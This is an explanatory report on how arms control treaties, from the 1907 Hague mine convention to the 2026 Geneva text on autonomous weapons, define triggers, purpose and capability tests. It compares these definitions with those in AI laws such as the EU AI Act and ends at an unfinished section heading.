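# How arms control treaties defined automatic and autonomous weapons, and what drafters of AI law can learn

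## The treaties, the AI laws and the parts of a legal definition

Arms control treaties are agreements in which states accept limits on the weapons they may make, keep or use. Several, beginning with a 1907 convention on sea mines, deal with weapons that act without a human decision at the moment of harm. These weapons include sea mines and landmines, munitions with their own sensors and, most recently, autonomous weapon systems. Each treaty's drafters had to define the devices they meant. Legislators who regulate artificial intelligence (AI) face much the same task, because an AI law has to distinguish the automated systems that create legal duties from the many that do not.

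### What a mine is

A soldier who fires a rifle picks a target, aims and pulls the trigger, and the harm follows within seconds. The user of a mine decides where and when to lay it, arms it and leaves. It explodes when the victim arrives, and the user may never learn who that was. *Banning Anti-Personnel Mines* (1998), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), draws the same contrast between most weapons, which someone must aim and fire, and anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off by stepping on them, handling them or disturbing a tripwire.

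A weapon is victim-activated when the person or vehicle it harms sets it off, and command-detonated when a human user sets it off. The same explosive charge can work either way. If a soldier watches a path and closes a switch as a patrol passes, the charge is command-detonated and is similar to a gun. If the soldier stretches a tripwire across the path and leaves, the charge is victim-activated.

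A mine can cause harm decades after it is laid. Mines from the Second World War were still occasionally killing and wounding people when the ICRC wrote, more than 50 years after the war ended. A mine also cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. The designer builds in whatever selection there is, through the pressure needed to set the mine off. Anti-personnel mines generally hold between 10 and 250 grams of explosive and go off under 0.5 to 50 kilograms of pressure. Anti-vehicle mines hold 2 to 9 kilograms of explosive and normally need 100 to 300 kilograms of pressure. An anti-vehicle mine will therefore usually not go off under someone on foot, but the pressure threshold is too crude to distinguish a tank from a bus.

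An automatic contact mine at sea explodes when a vessel strikes it, just as a landmine explodes when someone steps on it. Autonomous weapons use sensors and software instead of a pressure plate. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes them as weapons that can select targets and use force against them without human intervention.

### The treaties

The oldest of the texts is the *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). Both sides had used sea mines heavily in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and governments wanted to protect neutral trade but could not agree on a ban. *The Laws of Armed Conflicts* (Schindler and Toman, 1988) calls the result a compromise in which only two of the thirteen articles are clear and unequivocal. The convention binds its parties only in wars where every belligerent has joined it. According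 to a law article with the same name as the treaty, *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, the convention never strictly applied in any later war because of that condition and other defects, but it did influence customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states do.

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the CCW consists of a framework treaty with general provisions and five protocols with rules on particular weapons. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Amended Protocol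 II, the 1996 version of the mine rules, limits how armies may use anti-personnel mines without banning them. States join the protocols separately. In July 2023 the CCW had 126 parties and Amended Protocol II had 106.

The 1997 Ottawa Convention goes further and bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. At the opening ceremony that December, 121 countries signed it. It took effect fifteen months later, which the ICRC called the fastest entry into force of any multilateral arms treaty.

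The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that open in the air and scatter smaller explosive charges. Many of these charges fail to explode on landing and remain in fields and gardens, much like mines. The ban excludes some munitions whose charges carry sensors. The convention remains active, and *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) lists a meeting in Laos on cluster munitions among the main disarmament events of autumn 2026.

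Talks on autonomous weapons have taken place within the CCW since 2014, and in a Group of Governmental Experts since 2017. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report that describes a lethal autonomous weapon system in paragraph 25. That description (the 2026 Geneva text) is not part of any treaty and is not legally binding.

| Text | Agreed | In force | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII | 18 October 1907 | 26 January 1910 | Automatic contact mines at sea; torpedoes that miss |
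| CCW | 10 October 1980 | 1983 | Framework for protocols on particular weapons |
| Amended Protocol II to the CCW | 3 May 1996 | 3 December 1998 | Mines, booby-traps and other devices |
| Ottawa Convention | 18 September 1997 | 1 March 1999 | Anti-personnel mines |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 30 May 2008 | 1 August 2010 | Cluster munitions |
| 2026 Geneva text | 4 September 2026 | Not a treaty | Lethal autonomous weapon systems |

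### Consensus in the CCW

The CCW takes decisions by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), both UNODA officials, explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that consensus exists when no state formally objects. This differs from unanimity because a state may dislike parts of a text, and say so for the record, but still let it through. In practice, any one party can stop a decision. Ebo and Prizeman credit the rule with keeping a wide range of states in the CCW, including the militarily significant ones, but say it has also made substantive progress difficult.

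France asked in 1993 for a review of the CCW's mine rules, and government experts spent two years preparing it. The review conference opened in Vienna in September 1995 and deadlocked over anti-personnel mines. Two further sessions in Geneva in 1996 produced Amended Protocol II, which the ICRC and many governments thought inadequate. At the closing session, Canada announced that it would invite the countries that favoured a ban to a separate conference. Austria drafted a treaty, and 91 countries settled the text in Oslo in under three weeks in September 1997. Ebo and Prizeman record that the rules allowed a two-thirds vote where consensus proved impossible. Slow progress on cluster munitions in the CCW later helped push another group of states into the Oslo Process, the separate negotiations that produced the 2008 convention banning those weapons. The drawback of leaving the CCW was that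 the United States, Russia and China, which are parties to it, have joined neither ban.

The autonomous weapons talks have stayed within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 the parties told the expert group to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", that is, without settling whether it would become a treaty. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the result was no delegation's preferred outcome, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had brought changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

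The parties bargained even over the verb in the next mandate. Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to a news report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), and the United States was among those that opposed a specific mandate to do so. On 21 November 2026 the 128 parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an instrument. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

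### The AI laws

This report compares the treaties with five AI laws from the European Union, two American states and one city. The five laws regulate quite different things.

- GDPR Article 22, part of the EU's 2016 data protection regulation, protects people against decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing.
- New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has recently checked them for bias.
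- The EU AI Act of 2024 prohibits some uses of AI and places duties on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models.
- California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier models, the most heavily trained ones, to publish their safety plans, and requires frontier developers to report serious incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, places similar duties on large frontier developers.

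### How a definition sets the scope of a duty

A legal duty sets out what someone must or must not do, and a definition settles which things the duty covers. In the Ottawa Convention, Article 1 forbids a state to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. Article 4 gives it four years to destroy its stockpile, Article 5 gives it ten to clear the mines already in its ground, and Article 7 requires a first report within 180 days. All of these duties depend on the phrase "anti-personnel mine", which Article 2 defines. Changing that definition can increase or reduce the stock a state must destroy, even if the wording of the other articles stays the same.

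Definitions also build on one another. Article 2 defines an anti-personnel mine as a kind of "mine", and a mine as a kind of "munition", a word the convention leaves undefined. A device must meet all of these conditions, so one that a footstep sets off is not an anti-personnel mine unless it is also a munition designed to be placed under, on or near the ground or another surface. Hague Convention VIII, by contrast, has no definitions article, and most of its scope depends on the undefined term "automatic contact mines".

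A weapon that falls outside one treaty's definition may still be covered by other law. The Ottawa Convention does not cover mines that only a vehicle can set off, but the ICRC points out that the CCW's mine rules and customary law still apply to them.

Most of the definitions in these treaties and statutes combine some of six working parts.

- Trigger: the event that makes the thing act. For a contact mine it is the touch of a hull, and for a command-detonated charge it is the user's signal.
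- Purpose or capability: a purpose test asks what someone designed or intended the thing to do, and a capability test asks what it is able to do, whatever its designer had in mind. A kitchen knife passes a capability test for weapons and fails a purpose test.
- Exceptions: things that would otherwise fall within the words but that the drafters took out. An exception may also sit in the duty instead of the definition. The Ottawa Convention lets states keep a minimum number of mines for training deminers. Those are still anti-personnel mines, and the state must still report them.
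- Numbers: a threshold that someone can measure or count. Hague Convention VIII allows a drifting mine at most one hour of danger after its user loses control of it. Some AI laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, which drafters often write as a power of ten.
- Human involvement: a human-involvement test covers a system only if people play less than a stated part in what it does. The word "solely" in GDPR Article 22 is a test of this kind.
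- System boundary: the line around what counts as one thing. A radar, a computer that picks targets and a missile launcher might be one weapon or three pieces of equipment. The same puzzle arises with an AI agent, which is an AI model joined to software and tools that let it take a series of actions towards a goal. The software around the model, which gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, goes by the name of scaffold, and a law may reach the model, the scaffold or the two together.

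### Loopholes and unintended coverage

Definitions go wrong in two directions, and a well-known example from legal philosophy shows both. In 1958 H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. He observed that a car is plainly a vehicle, but that it is much less clear whether bicycles, roller skates or toy cars are. Lon Fuller replied the same year with a harder case, in which some townspeople want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial.

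Suppose the town council wants to keep walkers safe and the park quiet, and defines a vehicle as any machine with an engine and at least four wheels. This definition has a loophole because it excludes motorcycles, which have only two wheels, even though a teenager riding one across the lawn does the harm the rule addresses. It also has unintended coverage because it includes Fuller's truck and the gardener's ride-on mower. The truck has an engine and four wheels, but it is a statue that endangers nobody, and the council never meant to regulate statues.

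The council might try again and define a vehicle as anything on wheels that can carry a person. This covers the motorcycle, but it also covers wheelchairs and prams, and still covers the memorial truck. The council could add an exception for wheelchairs and prams, but then someone would have to decide whether a fast electric wheelchair counts as a wheelchair.

Whether a gap in a definition is a loophole depends on the harm being considered, not on whether the drafters overlooked it. They may have seen the gap and left it open to reach agreement. The Ottawa Convention does not treat an anti-vehicle mine as an anti-personnel mine merely because it has an anti-handling device, a part that sets off the mine when someone tampers with it. The negotiators wrote that exclusion into Article 2, and the ICRC describes such devices as a particular danger to soldiers and deminers.

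## Defining a weapon by what sets it off

Hague Convention VIII and the Ottawa Convention both define mines by what makes them explode. The Hague Convention, signed in 1907, covers mines that explode on contact, which leaves out the mines navies had by the Second World War that exploded without it. The Ottawa Convention, signed in 1997, covers mines set off by a person, however they detect that person, so its definition still applies to mines with sensors built years later. The EU AI Act is more like the 1907 text, because whether software counts as an AI system depends on how it works inside.

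### Contact mines and the one-hour rule

The delegates at The Hague knew the mine as a metal case full of explosive with horns sticking out of it. Wadlow (2019) dates the chemical horn to 1868. When a ship's hull bends the horn, a glass tube inside breaks and releases a liquid that completes an electric battery, which fires the charge. "Contact" accurately described this mechanism. "Automatic" distinguished such mines from those that a watcher on shore fired through a cable, so the 1907 text already separated victim-activated mines from command-detonated ones.

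The convention contains no general term for a sea mine. International law still does not define one, according to *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary by the think tank Chatham House of a workshop it ran with the Royal Navy and the US Naval War College. NATO defines a sea mine by its intended purpose, as an explosive device laid in the water or on the seabed to damage or sink ships, or to deter them from entering an area. This definition covers mines with any kind of trigger, including a switch operated by a person.

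In the English text that the U.S. Department of State publishes, Article I requires an anchored mine to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. An unanchored mine, which drifts with the current, must become harmless within an hour after the crew no longer controls it, regardless of when it entered the water. A crew could therefore trail a live mine on a line all day, and it could stay live for up to an hour after they let go.

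Chatham House gives two reasons for the limit. It allowed a warship fleeing a stronger enemy to drop mines in its wake and escape while they were live, but the mines would be harmless to merchant ships that passed later. The limit was also a compromise between the dominant naval powers, which wanted to ban mines, especially unanchored ones, and the emerging powers, which wanted to keep them for hampering pursuit and enforcing blockades.

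Other articles left states more room. Article II forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping", so a navy could comply by naming any military purpose as well. Under Article VI, states whose mines could not yet switch themselves off only had to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline.

### Magnetic and acoustic mines

Apart from a line on torpedoes, these rules apply only to automatic contact mines. An influence mine explodes when it detects a ship nearby. *Use of Naval Mines During an International Armed Conflict* (Pedrozo, 2024) lists pressure, sound, magnetic signatures, electrical fields, seismic activity and a count of passing ships among its possible triggers. A magnetic mine can lie on the seabed until a steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field above it. It can sink a neutral freighter just as a contact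 mine can, but the rules don't cover it because it explodes without contact.

Designers prepared magnetic and acoustic mines as early as the First World War, according to Wadlow, although the buoyant mines navies laid in that war worked by contact or by an antenna. Germany had developed both magnetic and acoustic mines before the Second World War began. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, Germany had about 1,500 magnetic mines in the spring of 1940, though it had originally ordered 50,000. The site also lists a pressure mine from 1943.

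At least one British politician assumed that the new mines were illegal. On 6 December 1939, J. Morgan, an MP, asked a question in Parliament that described "magnetic and similar mines" as "laid contrary to international law" (Hansard, 1939). Mr Shakespeare, answering for the Admiralty, said that the government was taking all possible steps against mines, but he did not address the legal point. Morgan did not say which rule the mines had broken. It could not have been Article I, since a magnetic mine is not a contact mine.

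Lawyers have disagreed ever since about how much this matters. Letts (2014), in *Beyond Hague VIII*, accepts that on a strict reading the convention covers no mines other than contact mines. He relies instead on the San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare in which a group of experts drew general principles from the convention and customary law. Under these principles, a belligerent may lay mines only for a legitimate military purpose. It must keep some control over them or be able to make them safe, give notice of its minefields, and record their locations so that someone can clear them after the war. Plotnikov, who uses Ukraine as a case study, asks whether a universal regime on naval mines exists. The ICRC's *Submarine mine*, a short reference entry, calls the rules "rendered obsolete by technological progress". That is too strong, at least for contact mines. Chatham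 House points out that navies still use them widely and that moored contact mines damaged two American warships, the Samuel B. Roberts in 1988 and the Tripoli in 1991.

The San Remo experts also fixed the definition by dropping the word "contact", so their one-hour rule applies to free-floating mines in general. But the manual is not a treaty, and a government that disputes its account of customary law can still rely on the narrower 1907 text.

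The delegates at The Hague expected their rules to become outdated. They set the convention's initial term at seven years and promised to reopen the question of contact mines six months before that term ended, unless a third peace conference had already settled it. That date fell in July 1916, during the First World War, and the third conference never met. Sweden later proposed a CCW protocol on naval mines, but it won little international support, according to *Naval mines* (2017).

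### "Presence, proximity or contact of a person"

The drafters of the CCW's original mine protocol chose a broader trigger in 1980, and the Ottawa negotiators took it over. Article 2 of the Ottawa Convention, which appears in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It must also be a mine that "will incapacitate, injure or kill one or more persons". (Amended Protocol II has the word "primarily" before "designed", a difference that belongs with purpose tests.)

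"Contact" is the narrowest of the three trigger words. It covers a foot on a pressure plate or a shin against a tripwire, even if the tripwire's charge is several metres away. "Proximity" covers a fuse that reacts when someone comes close, such as a sensor that picks up body heat. "Presence" is the widest because it implies no particular distance. An infrared beam across a doorway, for example, detects only that somebody is there. The convention does not define the three words, and they overlap. The overlap is useful to anyone enforcing the treaty, because if a manufacturer replaces the pressure plate with a beam, the treaty still covers the mine under "presence" instead of "contact".

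The words "of a person" are equally broad. They cover both soldiers and children, so a mine that could tell the two apart would still be an anti-personnel mine. They exclude a mine that only a vehicle can set off. The requirement of injury narrows the definition a little further by excluding devices such as trip flares. A person sets off a trip flare by walking into its wire, but the flare lights up the ground as a warning and does not normally hurt anyone.

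Russia's POM-3 mine is a good test of the Ottawa convention's wider wording, because nobody has to touch it to set it off. Rockets scatter the mine over an area, where it detects footsteps through a seismic sensor and launches a fragmentation charge upward as a person approaches. The Ottawa definition covers it because it includes mines set off by a person's presence or proximity, whereas a treaty limited to "contact" mines would not. Human Rights Watch described the POM-3 as a banned mine when it reported its use in Ukraine in March 2022. Russia has never joined the convention, so it is not bound by the ban.

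The phrase covers improvised devices for a similar reason, since it does not mention factories or armies. A jerrycan of home-made explosive under a home-made pressure plate is a munition that someone designed to explode when a person steps on it. If someone instead sets off the jerrycan with a mobile phone, it is command-detonated and falls outside the phrase. In their 2019 Oslo action plan, the parties agreed that states with improvised anti-personnel mines on their territory must apply all of the convention's duties to those mines.

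### Command detonation: the Claymore and Spider

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes victim-activated mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons and contrasts them with command-detonated mines, which the Ottawa Convention does not ban. The same weapon can be set up to be detonated by its victim or by an operator's command.

The standard example is the Claymore, a curved plastic box on short legs that blasts about 700 steel balls in one direction. A soldier usually fires it by squeezing a small hand generator connected by cable, and Ottawa parties may keep and use it in that form. If a tripwire sets it off instead, it is an anti-personnel mine and the convention bans it. A Claymore in storage is harder to classify because it has no trigger attached yet. So some parties have destroyed the tripwire fittings or altered the mines so that only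 a command signal can fire them.

Amended Protocol II is more permissive. It allows troops to use a Claymore on a tripwire without a fenced perimeter for up to 72 hours, as long as the mine is close to the unit that placed it and soldiers keep civilians out of the area.

The US Army's Spider system made the choice of trigger a software setting. Each unit holds six small grenade launchers and throws out tripwires. When someone walks into a wire, an operator at a remote control station receives a signal and decides whether to fire, which makes this command detonation. The original design also included a "battlefield override" that removed the operator from the sequence, so that the tripwire fired the grenade directly. This made Spider victim-activated, and a soldier could turn the override on without touching the munition. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners objected that the United States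 was about to start making anti-personnel mines again. The Army later removed the feature and fielded Spider as a munition that only an operator can fire.

Removing the override settled Spider's status under the Ottawa wording, but it did not settle how much the operator contributes. An operator who presses the button at every alert, without knowing whether a soldier or a shepherd has tripped the wire, produces much the same result as a mine. The munition is still command-detonated, because the trigger test depends only on whether a person fires the weapon, regardless of the quality of that person's decision.

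### Sentry guns and loitering munitions

The trigger phrase could apply to many weapons besides mines, but the rest of the Ottawa Convention's definition narrows its scope. A mine must be a munition designed to be "placed" on or near a surface, and it must explode.

A sentry gun that fires whenever its camera detects a person has the trigger that the convention describes. It is still not a mine, because the person's arrival fires a gun and does not explode a munition lying on the ground. A loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and dives onto a target, may explode because of a person's presence. It is not a mine either, because it is designed to fly and not to be placed. A drone that lands beside a path, waits, and explodes when somebody walks past would be much harder to exclude, since it rests on a surface, as a mine does, for most of the time it is in use.

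Whether these gaps are loopholes depends on which harm of mines the treaty is meant to address. If that harm is killing without a human decision when the weapon fires or explodes, they are loopholes, because a sentry gun does the same thing and the treaty does not cover it. But if the concern is explosives that stay in farmland for fifty years, a gun with a dead battery is a much smaller problem. The convention's preamble is mostly about the lasting harm: dead and injured civilians, refugees who cannot go home, and consequences that continue for years after armies lay the mines.

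### The ICRC's proposal for autonomous weapons

In August 2026, shortly before the CCW's expert group adopted its report, the ICRC tried to extend the phrase to weapons other than mines. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a new paragraph, 35 bis, that would prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapon systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover any system "the target profile of which otherwise represents one or more persons".

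A target profile is the general description that a weapon compares with its sensor readings. The ICRC's examples include the shape, the infrared or radar signature, and the speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. The addition makes sense because a mine reacts to a physical event, such as a pull on a tripwire, whereas an autonomous weapon reacts when its readings match a stored pattern, which may represent a person indirectly. A weapon that homes in on anything shaped like a rifle, or on the radio signal of a particular phone, in practice targets whoever carries it. "Otherwise represents" seems to be meant for such cases, but a government could argue that the profile represents an object rather than a person.

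The ICRC proposal also covers systems "designed or used" in this way, while the Ottawa definition has only "designed". A drone built to attack tanks would therefore fall under the ban once a unit set it to attack people. But the paragraph applies only to "LAWS", so a weapon must first meet the 2026 Geneva text's description of a lethal autonomous weapon system.

The legal argument for the ban concerns people whom soldiers may not attack. A combatant who surrenders, or who is too badly wounded to fight, becomes protected within seconds. The ICRC observes that a soldier laying down a rifle could look to a sensor like one about to shoulder it. The organization finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of unlawful killing. Attacks by swarms of such weapons could leave no survivors, which the laws of war forbid.

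The claim that machines cannot recognise surrender may weaken as image recognition improves. The ICRC also argues that whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know which person will trigger it, or when or where, and so cannot judge that person's status in advance. Better recognition would reduce mistakes, but the user would still be making no judgement about the individual who dies.

The ICRC also supports the ban on practical grounds, because police forces and armed groups might acquire weapons built to attack people. It believes the ban would restrict armies little at present, since they mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships. It cites the 1868 declaration on exploding bullets and the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as bans that states adopted before armies had fielded the weapons, and that then held. However, the same paper reports growing military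 interest in loitering munitions and a widening range of targets, so the ban may soon restrict armies more.

The main argument against the ban is that it is absolute. It would apply "in all circumstances", including on a fenced strip along a fortified border where no civilian can enter, which is where a sentry gun is easiest to justify. The United States argued in a 2018 working paper for the same expert group that autonomous functions can make weapons more precise and reduce harm to civilians. On that view, a trigger test is too blunt because it treats precise and imprecise weapons alike. The ICRC concedes that military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their likely adversaries do, and the same reluctance would apply here.

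Other critics think the ban covers too little. *Targeting people* (2019), by the British disarmament group Article 36, supports a ban on targeting people but stresses that it would leave many of the dangers of autonomous weapons in place. A weapon triggered by the profile of a truck passes the test in paragraph 35 bis even if the truck is full of people. The ICRC seems to agree, since its working paper pairs the ban with another new provision that would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Earlier drafts of the expert group's text contained that restriction, but it was gone by the summer of 2026.

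Governments have not taken up the anti-personnel ban so far, and the ICRC (2026) regretted that the November review conference did not produce a clear negotiating mandate. The ICRC's blog post of 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), calls on governments to revisit the ban.

### AI laws that define by technique

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon does not require AI, so a weapon set off by a pressure plate can qualify. The EU AI Act takes the opposite approach, and its rules depend first on whether a product is an "AI system".

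Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some level of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. Most of these elements exclude very little software. Almost any automated program has some autonomy, "may" makes adaptation optional, and much ordinary software produces recommendations or decisions. The word "infers" is therefore what separates AI systems from other software.

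Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, partly explains what "inference" means. A system can infer through machine learning, in which it derives its behaviour from data, or through logic-based methods, which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. The recital excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons" to carry out operations automatically.

In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the definition of an AI system. They exclude basic data processing, such as sorting and filtering a database by fixed instructions, and simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's. They also exclude classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a hand-written formula. Yet they treat an early medical expert system, which reasons from rules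 that doctors supplied, as capable of inference. It is hard to see a firm principle that separates the chess program from the expert system, since people wrote the knowledge in both. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the definition.

Suppose two employers screen job applications. One trains a model on past hires, and the model learns to mark down people with a gap in their employment. The other has a programmer write a one-line rule that rejects anyone with a gap of more than six months. The same applicants may lose their chance at both firms, but only the first employer is using an AI system and has to follow the Act's rules for high-risk uses. Other law, including the rules on automated decisions, may still apply to the second.

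Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage simple software can do. The government took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported while claiming benefits. People with irregular work appeared to have under-reported, and the system sent them demands for repayment. In 2021 a Federal Court judge put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.7 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. A European government that built the same system would probably be outside the AI Act, because the Act's definition of AI requires inference and dividing by 26 is not inference.

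Still, there are good reasons to define AI by technique. If the Act covered every program that makes decisions, it would unintentionally cover a vast range of products, including payroll software and thermostats. Some of its duties also make sense only for systems that learn. A duty to check training data for bias, for example, cannot apply to a program that has none. Anyone can read a hand-written rule to find out why it rejected an applicant, but this is often impossible with a trained model.

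The weakness of defining AI by its technique is that a developer can change the technique without changing the effect. A company could train a model, find out which factors drive its scores, and write them into a short list of fixed rules. The word "solely" in Recital 12 helps, because people did not devise those rules by themselves. But a regulator who sees only the finished list might have trouble proving where it came from. The word "contact" failed because it did not cover newer machines, whereas "infers" covers them fairly well but excludes older and simpler ones.

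US federal law puts more weight on what a system produces. A 2020 statute, which other federal laws borrow from, defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". These words alone might cover a thermostat. But the next sentence also describes technique. It says AI systems perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use "model inference" to formulate options. It is not clear whether a system has to match that description to count as AI.

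On 29 September 2026 an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The order left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November in *What's In A Name?*. Federal law therefore covers the same systems as before, and the new name applies to all of them, including those that nobody would describe as superintelligent.

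## Designed for, primarily designed for, or capable of

A mine laid for tanks may also go off under a person, and a laser that measures distances may also blind someone. A definition based only on what triggers a weapon can't settle such cases, so drafters add a purpose test or a capability test. The wordings generally get broader from "specifically designed" in a 1995 treaty to "is capable of" in the 2026 Geneva text, which is not a treaty. The EU AI Act uses a purpose test for high-risk systems and a capability test for general-purpose models.

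### Blinding lasers: "specifically designed"

The CCW's fourth protocol, the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The ban applies whether blinding is the weapon's "sole combat function" or one of several. The protocol protects "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses.

Armies have many lasers that can blind. Rangefinders measure the distance to a target and designators mark it for guided bombs, and either can burn the retina of someone who looks into the beam at close range. A ban on every laser capable of blinding would have prohibited these tools, and the military powers would hardly have accepted it.

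The United States at first opposed any ban. Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, told a preparatory meeting in January 1995 that a protocol would obstruct legitimate uses of lasers for little humanitarian gain, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch recorded, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision". Six weeks later the review conference in Vienna adopted almost the same words. The purpose test made the ban acceptable to the United States because it still allowed the lasers the country wanted to keep.

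Dazzlers are lasers that briefly overwhelm a person's sight. Soldiers have used them at checkpoints to stop drivers who ignore other warnings. The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, so the ban does not cover a weapon designed to cause temporary glare, even if it can injure an eye at short range.

The ban also doesn't cover lasers designed to disable enemy optics, as Laser Focus World reported when the protocol was new. A gunner looking through a magnifying sight may receive more of the beam than the naked eye would, but the ban doesn't protect that gunner because the sight enhances the gunner's vision. Article 3 excludes blinding that is a side effect of a legitimate military use. States must still take all feasible precautions against blinding people by accident, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists.

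The phrase "one of their combat functions" broadens the test. In 1995 the Chinese arms maker Norinco was advertising a portable laser, the ZM-87, partly for injuring or dazzling the eyes of enemy soldiers. This use alone would bring the laser under the ban. But the evidence of that use came from the company's own brochure, and a more careful manufacturer could have sold the same laser for use against gunsights.

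### Mines: "primarily designed"

*Amended Protocol II* defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed to be exploded by the presence ...". Because of the word "primarily", anyone applying the definition has to rank a mine's purposes. A manufacturer might build a mine to stop both trucks and people on foot. If the manufacturer can show that trucks were the main target, the device is still a mine under the protocol, but it is exempt from the stricter rules for anti-personnel mines, such as the ban on mines that deminers cannot detect.

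The states that explained the word "primarily" gave a much narrower reason for it. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996), Germany's delegate read out a statement for twenty countries, including the United States, Britain and France, at the session of 3 May 1996 that adopted the protocol. They understood "primarily" to make clear that a mine designed for vehicles did not become an anti-personnel mine just because it had an anti-handling device. Matheson, who had argued against the laser ban the year before, said that the United States agreed entirely. Austria repeated the explanation in a formal declaration in July 1998, which is reproduced in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

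None of this is in the protocol. Russia and China both made statements about other articles that afternoon, but neither joined the German statement, so they remained free to give "primarily" its ordinary meaning. The ICRC called the word one of the protocol's significant weaknesses. It feared that governments would read the definition as excluding dual-purpose mines, even if one of their purposes was to kill people on foot. This was a practical concern because several types of mine designed to go off under both people and vehicles already existed.

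The CCW's 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons covers weapons "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. Armies make white phosphorus shells mainly to produce smoke, so most of them fall outside the definition, even though burning phosphorus causes terrible wounds. India's delegate recalled in August 2026 that the phrase had led to disagreement, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

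### Dropping the adverb: the Ottawa Convention and Canada's act

The Ottawa negotiators removed "primarily" in 1997. A mine designed to be set off by a person is therefore an anti-personnel mine under the convention, even if it also has another purpose. The ICRC considered this one of the main achievements of the negotiations. In place of "primarily", the negotiators added a sentence to Article 2 that makes an exception for vehicle mines with anti-handling devices. It closely follows the statement Germany had read out the year before. The exception has caused arguments, but it is limited to a specific feature, whereas "primarily" could excuse any mine with a second purpose.

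The convention kept the word "designed", which leaves room to argue that it does not cover mines that a person can set off but that the maker intended only for vehicles. Some anti-vehicle mines have a tilt rod, a thin upright stick that fires the mine when something pushes it over. The underside of a truck will push it over, but someone walking through long grass may do so too. Some governments and campaign groups read the convention as covering any mine capable of being set off by a person. Others rely on the word "designed" and look at what the maker meant the fuse to do.

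Canada widened the test when it turned the convention into national law. The *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Implementation Act* (1997) covers any mine "designed, altered or intended" to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. The convention places duties on states, but the act creates crimes that individuals can commit, with up to five years in prison for the most serious cases. Few individuals design mines, but some modify them. A person who fits a tripwire to a command-detonated Claymore has altered it, so the act covers the mine regardless of what its original designer intended.

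"Intended" is broader still, because it requires no physical change to the mine. The act does not specify whose intention counts, but the natural reading includes the person who has the mine and plans to use it. On that reading, a defendant would not be able to rely on the manufacturer's manual.

The Canadian act also requires only that the mine be "capable of" incapacitating, injuring or killing, whereas the convention requires that it "will" do so. A prosecutor therefore does not have to show that a particular mine would have worked. The act combines a purpose test for the trigger with a capability test for the harm, so an unaltered tilt-rod mine that everyone involved intends for trucks still seems to fall outside it.

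### Autonomous weapons: "is capable of"

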